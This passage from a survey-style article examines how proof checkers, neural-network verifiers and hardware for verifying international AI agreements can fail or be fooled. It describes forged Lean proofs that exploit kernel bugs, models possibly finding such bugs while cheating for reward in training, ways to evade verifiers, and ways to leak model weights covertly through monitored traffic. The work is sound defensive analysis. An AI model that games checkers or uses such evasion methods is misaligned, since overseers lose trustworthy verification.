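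In July, one proof exploited two different bugs, one in Lean and one in Nanoda. The Lean bug left a space that nobody checked, and an attacker could fill it with anything, including an expression chosen to fool a second checker. It may have been luck that both programs had a usable bug in the same week, but somebody or some model had to combine them. Kumar believes that the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the Nanoda bug. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggests that the bugs surfaced together because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If so, the same models will search every kernel at about the same time. An attacker would then be more likely to have a bug for each kernel at once, but so would the people who fix them.

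Lean (2026) attributes the three August bugs to adversarial testing with AI. Max notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI looked for all of them on purpose or whether a model found some while cheating in training. Companies reward models for proofs that Lean accepts, so a model may learn to look for bugs although nobody asked it to. Max has bet Thomas $256 that, within a year, somebody will publish an AI-generated proof that passes Comparator but has a flaw that takes at least two experienced Lean programmers 48 hours or more to discover. Thomas expects more bugs but doubts that one could stay hidden that long, because programmers can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean and examine it in many ways.

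Trying to prove a checker correct can reveal a fault that comparing checkers would miss, because the proof fails at the faulty step. *Keel* (2026) gives an example from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux can load small programs that come with a proof that they are safe, and a checker called BCF examines those proofs. Keel's developers were proving their replacement for BCF correct when they got stuck on one of BCF's rules and found that it lacked a necessary condition. They then forged proofs that exploited the fault, which a Linux kernel with BCF accepted and one with Keel rejected. On the files that BCF's developers had used to evaluate it, BCF left 7.2% of the proof steps unchecked.

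### Comparing the tools around the kernel

Most of the evidence on how often checkers agree comes from ordinary submissions, not attacks. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested language models on 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Models could prove either a conjecture or its negation, and a proof counted only if it passed SafeVerify, which does much the same job as Comparator. As a cross-check, Adamczewski also ran all of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions through Comparator.

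SafeVerify accepted 147 of the model's solutions and Comparator accepted 144. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements all had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources. The comparison therefore exposed problems with the statements and with computing limits, but no forged proof. It could not have exposed a kernel bug, because both tools replay proofs through the official Lean kernel, which Adamczewski lists among the things the study still had to trust.

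Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, compared three tools on 1,000 requests that users had sent to their proof-checking service. Their tool takes about a second for a typical request, compared with ten seconds for SafeVerify and 96 for Comparator. Their tool is faster mainly because it assumes that Lean's kernel has already checked everything in the file, so it doesn't replay the file through the kernel.

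The AXLE tool agreed with Comparator on all 938 requests for which Comparator finished in time, but both tools rejected 880 of these. Only the other 58 tested the most important question, whether AXLE, the faster tool, accepts proofs that the stricter Comparator would refuse. With no failures in 58 cases, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Xin and colleagues point out that somebody could deliberately write a false proof that passes their tool and fails the other two. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that the other tools accepted, in each case because of how Lean names private parts of a file, so it raised a false alarm on about one valid proof in eight.

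### What two kernels still share

A user who runs Comparator with an up-to-date Nanoda has two kernels, but only one of nearly everything else.

Both kernels check the same statement, so if it doesn't express what the mathematician meant, a correct proof of it will pass any number of kernels. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes automatic searches for such errors in published Lean test problems, which turned up 4,833 warnings and 399 proven defects. Many come from Lean's conventions. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and 2 − 3 is zero in the natural numbers. A statement written without accounting for these conventions may be false, or true for a trivial reason.

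DeMillo and Lipton's argument is stronger here than it is for the July bug. They recall Euler's formula, which says that a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. For a picture frame the result is 0, and mathematicians took about a century to settle on a definition that excludes such shapes. An AI model that translates a conjecture into Lean can make the same kind of mistake by choosing a definition that is too broad.

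An AI agent wrote the statements in *OEIS Open*, and Adamczewski used them without further review and expects some to be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) were stricter with 68 harder conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős problems, checked the 18 statements written by their own software against the originals. Some challenges also leave a blank for the solver to fill in, such as whether a conjecture is true or false. A solver can put the conjecture itself in the blank and prove it equivalent to itself, which Comparator would accept. Comparator's developers say somebody must check all such answers separately.

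Both kernels also read the same export file, so if the export program omits or changes something, even two correct kernels will check the wrong proof. The sandbox is another shared point of failure, because a solver's file that escapes it could alter the trusted statement before the two are compared. The current sandbox has a known weakness, so Comparator's recommended command includes an extra restriction. The developers expect Linux 7.1 to remove the weakness.

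Building Mathlib from source takes a long time, so Lean offers a prebuilt copy to download, called a cache. The Comparator documentation allows this if the user trusts that nobody has changed the definitions in it. If an attacker altered the cache so that "prime number" meant something slightly different, the trusted file and the solver's file would both use the altered definition, Comparator would find that they match, and both kernels would accept the proof. As with other tool substitutions, the remedy is to build Mathlib from source on another machine and compare the results. Lean 4.33.0 made this easier, because identical build results now always give byte-identical archives, whichever machine produced them.

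Some proofs rely on even more shared code, because Lean can run a compiled program for long calculations and accept its answer without a kernel check. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) described a case where the compiled code and the formal definition of a text-handling function disagreed. For a request for one character at an extremely distant position, the definition gave empty text and the compiled code gave the whole text. That contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. A proof's list of axioms shows whether it used this shortcut, so Comparator's usual settings would reject this one.

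*The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a case even closer to a supply-chain attack. Its proof used compiled checkers, which Lean finds by name without confirming that they were built from the definitions in the proof. In a small trial, a checker compiled from an outdated definition led Lean to accept a contradiction. Replaying the proof through another kernel would not catch this error, because a replay doesn't rerun the compiled code. The paper therefore includes a second proof in which the kernel checks every step.

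### Programs that verify neural networks

Neural network verifiers are harder to check because they usually produce no proof that a second program could replay. Suppose the maker of a network that reads traffic signs wants to know whether changing an image's brightness by up to 2% could make the network misread a stop sign. A verifier calculates limits on the network's outputs across all images in that range, and returns "verified" if no output within those limits is a mistake.

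A "falsified" answer is easier to check than a "verified" one, because the tool can supply a counterexample, an image that the network gets wrong, and anyone can run the network on it. In recent editions of the annual verification competition, the organisers have done this, and have penalised wrong answers much more heavily than they reward right ones. If one verifier returns "verified" and another produces a working counterexample, the first is wrong. Several competitions have caught verifiers giving wrong answers this way. Users of Gauge and Plumb don't always have such a way to settle a disagreement.

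But when no tool finds a counterexample, no disagreement arises. One tool may then return "verified" on a problem that defeated all the others, and the organisers can't easily tell whether it is better or has a bug. *SoundnessBench*, a set of test problems for verifiers, was built to fill this gap. Each of its networks is trained to contain a known counterexample that the usual search methods have trouble finding. A verifier that answers "verified" for one of these problems must have a bug. The benchmark exposed bugs in well-established tools. Because the right answer is known in advance, it can catch a fault that several tools share, as the invalid proofs in the Lean Kernel Arena can. But it can only catch faults that its own networks trigger.

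Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity raise a deeper objection in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). Verifiers normally prove something about a network's exact mathematical output, but the output on a real computer also depends on the order of the additions. Someone could build a network that contains the earlier sum of 100,000,000, −100,000,000 and 1, and that behaves well if the result is 1 and badly if it is 0. A verifier using exact arithmetic would calculate the sum as 1 and approve the network, but the network would misbehave on a chip whose order of addition gives 0.

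The researchers built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its calculations, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. A second verifier would not have helped if it made the same assumption about those calculations. Neither program would have a bug in the usual sense, because both would have proved a true statement about a network that differs from the one in use.

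One response is to verify the calculation as the deployed machine performs it, including its rounding. Szász and colleagues argue that this takes far more computing. The proof would also apply to only one setup, so it might not hold after a software update. Rounding rarely changes the answer for an honestly made network with a comfortable safety margin, so the attack matters most when the network's maker has a reason to deceive the person checking it.

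## Design studies: verification hardware that rival parties can both trust

When one state inspects another's AI systems, each side has to expect the other to cheat. Suppose two states agree that neither will deploy a model that solves more than 20 of Gauge's 100 hacking tasks. The Prover, which owns Heron, worries that the Verifier will use the test to steal the model. The Verifier worries that the Prover will run an altered Gauge, or run the genuine version on a weaker model and claim it is Heron. Each side is willing to run the test on its own computer but won't accept the other's.

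A third computer doesn't solve the problem, because it would probably contain chips from the same suppliers. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that a handful of companies design and make the specialised chips used for leading models, in fewer than 20 factories. They also assume an opponent with a state's resources that might spend billions of dollars to evade an agreement.

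No state has used the following designs in an agreement on AI. The evidence consists of design studies, developers' descriptions of their own systems, and laboratory trials of equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads.

### Backdoors in chips and firmware

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, considers using security features inside the Prover's own AI chips, which could observe the computation directly. But the Verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips, and the Prover controls the building where they run. A flaw in a finished chip's circuits normally can't be repaired, and replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

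Checking a chip for a backdoor is like checking a program against its source code, but it takes more steps. Inspectors have to show that the physical layout matches the claimed layout, that the claimed layout matches the design, and that the design contains no backdoor. To examine the physical layout, technicians remove the chip's layers one by one and scan each with an electron microscope. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so a laboratory could save time by grinding 100 copies down to different depths and scanning them all at once.

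Scanning destroys the chips, so inspectors can check only a random sample. If 1% of the chips had a backdoor that scanning always reveals, scanning about 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding one, and would cost $9 million at the same price. The sample also has to come from the machines that the inspectors will rely on, since an attacker might alter only those.

Inspectors could compare a chip's layout with its design by re-running the programs that generated the layout, the equivalent of a reproducible build in software. But the programs may give different results each time, and they can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for a single design.

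Thompson's problem also applies to firmware, the low-level software stored on a chip. Many chips have a feature called secure boot, which checks the software the chip loads at start-up. The firmware also reports on itself, so malicious firmware can report that it is the clean version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites Thompson's lecture on this point and suggests physically scanning the memory that holds the first firmware to run. Inspectors also need the firmware's correct hash, which normally comes from the chip's designer. If they don't trust the designer, the two parties could simulate a compliant start-up together and record the hash themselves.

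The Verifier could also run the same computation on devices from several suppliers and compare the results. This would reveal a backdoor that only one supplier had planted, but it would miss matching backdoors that several suppliers had coordinated, perhaps on a government's orders.

Some designs build the redundancy into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design with about 10,000 small security blocks spread across a chip, each of which separately checks that the chip has a licence to compute. Another design puts a single guard processor in a tamper-proof case, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The 10,000 blocks would help against somebody who disables a few of them, but not against the designer, who is the source of them all. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least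 mature. Counters that measure a chip's computing would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to become widespread enough.

### How attestation works

Attestation is the usual way to show a distant party which software a machine is running. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts so that other software on the machine can't read it or secretly change it. A test of Heron might go like this:

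1. The Verifier sends the Prover's machine a new random number, so that the Prover can't reuse an old report.
2. The machine loads Gauge into the protected environment. The chip's security processor computes a hash, called the launch measurement, that covers the firmware, the operating system and Gauge.
3. Gauge tests Heron. It then asks the chip for a report and supplies a hash of the random number, the score and Heron's weights.
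4. The chip puts the launch measurement and this hash into a report and signs it with a private key stored in the chip.
5. The Verifier checks the signature, using a certificate in which the chip's maker vouches for that key.
6. The Verifier compares the launch measurement with the value that the genuine Gauge should give.

Attestation depends on trusting the chip maker. Anyone who controls the maker's signing key can issue a certificate for a key that belongs to no real chip, then use that key to sign any report. However many laboratories examined such a report, they could all accept it, because they would all check it against the same maker's certificate. Everyone who relies on the maker's attestations therefore depends on a common source.

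The Verifier could require matching results from an Intel machine and an AMD machine, so that an attacker would have to compromise two manufacturers. But both companies are American, so this would do little to reassure a rival of the United States.

The chips can also fail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's protected-computing and related security features. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys by attaching inexpensive hardware to the memory connections. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to stop such attacks. This limit may be acceptable to a company that rents servers from a large cloud provider, but under an AI agreement the Prover owns the servers and can work on them in private.

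### Attested builds and named checkers

Attestation can also replace a rebuilder. In *Kettle*, Arko and Asad (2026) describe a build system from their company, Confidential.ai. It builds software inside a protected virtual machine and records the source version, dependencies, build tools and hashes of the finished files. The chip signs a report containing the hash of this record. A user then checks one signature and a few hashes instead of repeating the build.

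An attested build doesn't have to give the same result twice. This would help on PyPI, where rebuilds rarely match exactly. Attested builds would also help companies that keep their source secret, because a company can send its code into the virtual machine over an encrypted connection.

The user still needs to know the correct launch measurement for the virtual machine. Confidential.ai publishes the recipe for the machine's image and makes the image reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it and calculate the expected measurement. Rebuilding one image is much less work than rebuilding every package.

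The record shows which tools took part in a build, but not whether any of them was malicious. If the altered copy of strip from the NixOS experiment had been used, its hash would appear in the record and the chip would sign it. Arko and Asad's threat model also excludes invasive physical attacks by whoever operates the hardware.

The software that examines attestation reports is a verification tool too, so an attacker may try to replace it. Checking services need a separate module for each type of protected environment because each has its own report format. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, count 11 such modules in Trustee, an open-source checking service. The modules run inside the service with full privileges, so a bug in one can compromise the checks on every type of chip.

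In TrustMee, the machine being checked sends the checking module along with its report, or names one for the service to download. This is safe only because the service computes the module's hash, runs the module in a sandbox, and includes the hash in the signed result. If an attacker substitutes a module that approves everything, the hash won't match any on the user's approved list, and the user rejects the result. The service must also choose its rules without relying on the module's output, since a malicious module could falsely label the report as coming from an Intel chip.

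Users can instead approve any module that a particular company has signed. They then get updates without changing their list, but they also accept an old, faulty version until its signature expires or the company revokes it.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues tested TrustMee with reports from two Intel environments and one AMD environment, and with two software schemes that Trustee didn't support. The service needed no changes for any of them. But it can't detect a fault in an approved module. A module with a bug like those in the Lean kernel would still have the right hash, and would give everyone the same wrong verdict.

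A second module written by different programmers would offer some protection. For Intel reports, the researchers couldn't easily adapt Intel's own checking library, so they used a separate open-source one. A cautious user could run both libraries and investigate if their results differ, although both would still depend on Intel's signing key.

### A data centre with divided control

Scher and Thiergart discuss a mutually trusted data centre, where the Verifier could re-run parts of the Prover's work without learning the Prover's secrets. They rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that it would take one to six years to develop. Stronger chip security would help but might require new AI chips. The parties could also restrict how much data leaves the building and employ on-site staff who have little contact with the outside world.

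*Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains how two rivals could share such a place by dividing control of it. The Verifier supplies the chips, guards them and runs the tests, which gives the Prover little chance to falsify a result. The Prover controls everything around the chips. It blocks cables and radio signals, supervises the operators, checks that they carry no storage devices out, and limits what information leaves. If the Verifier's chips had a hidden transmitter for stealing Heron's weights, the Prover's shielding would block the signal. If the only output is "pass" or "fail", each test reveals at most one bit of information.

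Here, neither side needs to trust the other's equipment, but the Verifier needs chips it can trust. Such chips are hard to get for a state whose rival controls the leading chip makers. Older or slower chips from a friendly supplier might be enough, since the Verifier re-runs only a sample of the work, but they would have to reproduce the rounding of the Prover's chips closely enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

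### The Secure Gateway

A trusted data centre can check only the work that the Prover brings to it. Cankaya and colleagues designed the Secure Gateway Device to expose work that the Prover leaves out. The device would sit on every connection between an AI data centre and the outside world and produce the traffic hashes that the Verifier samples.

Either side could misuse such a device. The Prover could hide messages in parts of the traffic that the hashes don't cover, and the Verifier's hashing processor could send the Prover's secrets out with the hashes. The design doesn't look for a processor that both sides trust. Each side uses its own processors and watches what the other's produce. For outgoing traffic, it works as follows:

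1. A component called an active warden overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. It also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message.
2. The Verifier's processor computes hashes of the packets' contents.
3. A passive optical splitter, which has no processor or software, divides the light in the fibre that carries the hashes. The Prover receives a copy, recomputes every hash and confirms that nothing else is going to the Verifier.
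4. The Prover's own device adjusts the timing of the hashes before they leave, in case the Verifier's processor has hidden a message in their timing. Another splitter lets the Verifier confirm that the hashes haven't changed.

Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, prevent the Prover from interfering with the Verifier's line.

The warden needs random numbers because some header fields must be unpredictable to keep outsiders from hijacking a connection. If one party chose those numbers, it could use them to send messages, so the two parties produce them jointly with a coin-flip protocol. Each party's device picks a number in secret and commits to it, for example by publishing a hash. Once both have committed, they reveal their numbers and combine them digit by digit, writing 1 where the binary digits differ and 0 where they match. If the Prover's number is 1011 and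 the Verifier's is 0110, the result is 1101. As long as one party chose at random, the other can't control the result. Both can check through their splitters that the warden used that result.

This removes the need for a processor that both parties trust. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is good enough against a highly capable adversary. With the gateway, neither rival has to trust the other's processor, but each still needs a supplier that it trusts. If both bought from one maker that had altered all the processors, the Verifier's could leak secrets while the Prover's failed to report it.

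The design also assumes that the gateway is the only way for data to leave the building, so somebody has to watch for hidden radio links and for signals sent through power lines or heat. The gateway doesn't observe the computing inside, so it can't stop secret work, and it doesn't restrict hidden messages going in.

The Prover can hide data even in traffic that passes through the gateway, because a check that tolerates noise leaves room for about 0.1 bits per output token. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each could leak about 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This estimate assumes that the cluster runs at full capacity and that the Prover controls all its output. Exact re-running, if it worked at this scale, would leave the Prover much less room to hide data.

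The Prover could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the points where answers break off. A cluster of this size would normally have about 96 failures a day, which could carry roughly 1,000 bits. That is too little to steal a model but more than enough to report whether a secret experiment worked.

Nobody has built the gateway. The researchers' Python simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, but a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. Other teams have built wardens that work at that speed, so the gap may not be a serious obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device. They also want security specialists to try to break it, which would test the central idea better than measuring its speed would.

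### Equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have faced the same conflict for more than thirty years. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead by measuring its radiation, but the measurements would reveal secrets of its design. The usual proposal is an information barrier, which NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, describes as a device that processes the data against agreed criteria and shows only pass or fail. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) says that this shifts the problem from the warhead to the barrier itself. The host must be sure that the device doesn't leak, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch.

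In 2007, Britain and Norway started trying to build the equipment together. A presentation published by the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA, 2016) lists joint design of hardware and software among the project's methods. One prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material, and another measured the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. The countries also rehearsed inspections. In the 2010 exercise, according to UK Government (2012), the host supplied and operated the measuring equipment but agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection.

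Random selection makes tampering risky. Suppose an inspector picks one of ten identical devices at random for the measurement and then takes apart some of the others, and that taking a device apart always reveals tampering. If the inspector takes apart only one, the host's best plan is to alter five, which gives a 28% chance that an altered device makes the measurement undetected. If the inspector takes apart all nine of the others, the host's best chance is 10%. The host can use the same procedure on devices that the inspector supplied. The procedure gives either side little protection against tampering in a chip's circuits that its laboratories can't recognise.

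Kütt and Glaser (2019) concluded in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that three decades of work had produced no viable inspection system with an information barrier, because nobody had satisfied host and inspector at the same time. They proposed using very old processors, and their prototype runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. It is implausible that anyone then planted a backdoor for a device nobody had yet designed. The processor also has only 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its entire circuit from photographs.

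In the trial, the prototype first recorded the radiation from a cobalt-60 source as its template. It then had to distinguish this source alone from the same source with a little caesium-137 added. Across 150 measurements of each, the scores for the two were clearly separate. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the radiation levels expected in an inspection. The trial therefore showed that the old processor is powerful enough, but it used small laboratory sources instead of warheads, and nobody tried to tamper with the device.

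Manufacturers still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that a chip is old or compare it with the known circuit under an X-ray microscope. They would also need to check the prototype's two custom circuit boards. The processor is too slow to run a language model or hash a data centre's traffic, but it could compare two hashes and switch on a light if they matched.

Under New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, inspectors had to send their equipment to the host country 30 days in advance, and the host stored it between inspections. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) therefore tested a way to tell whether a device had changed while out of the inspector's hands. Before handing it over, the inspector runs it with a secret series of random settings and records the results. After getting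 it back, the inspector repeats the series and compares the results.

Radioactive decay is random, so even an untouched device gives slightly different results. For each pair of measurements, the researchers calculated

(1/1024) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′),

where p and p′ are the counts in one of the detector's 1,024 energy channels before and after, and the sum covers all the channels. For an untouched device the result should be about 1. A channel that counted 400 and then 440 contributes 40²/840, or about 1.9.

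They attacked the device through numpy, which Inspect also depends on. A hidden script replaced some numpy functions while the analysis program ran, so the program's hash stayed the same. In one attack, the script added 10% to the counts between 2 and 3 p.m., the time of the supposed inspection, to hide the removal of 10% of a weapon's material. In the other, it adjusted the counts whenever the total differed from an expected value.

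| Attack | Alarm threshold | Alarms with the untouched device | Alarms with the altered device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra counts at a set time | 2 | 0 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Counts adjusted towards an expected total | 4 | 1 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

The test caught the timed attack because the random settings included the device's clock. The researchers raised the threshold for the other attack because the detector's response had drifted, probably with the temperature, an adjustment they admit was somewhat ad hoc. They also ran each pair of tests in one place within a few hours, whereas a real device would travel between countries.

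Because the method compares a device with its own earlier behaviour, it can't reveal tampering done before the first run. If the inspector's copy of numpy had been malicious from the start, both runs would have matched. An attacker could also write code that acts only when the detector recognises weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. The researchers tested with caesium-137, which would not trigger such code. Inspectors could test with uranium and plutonium samples instead, but those are much harder to bring to an inspection.
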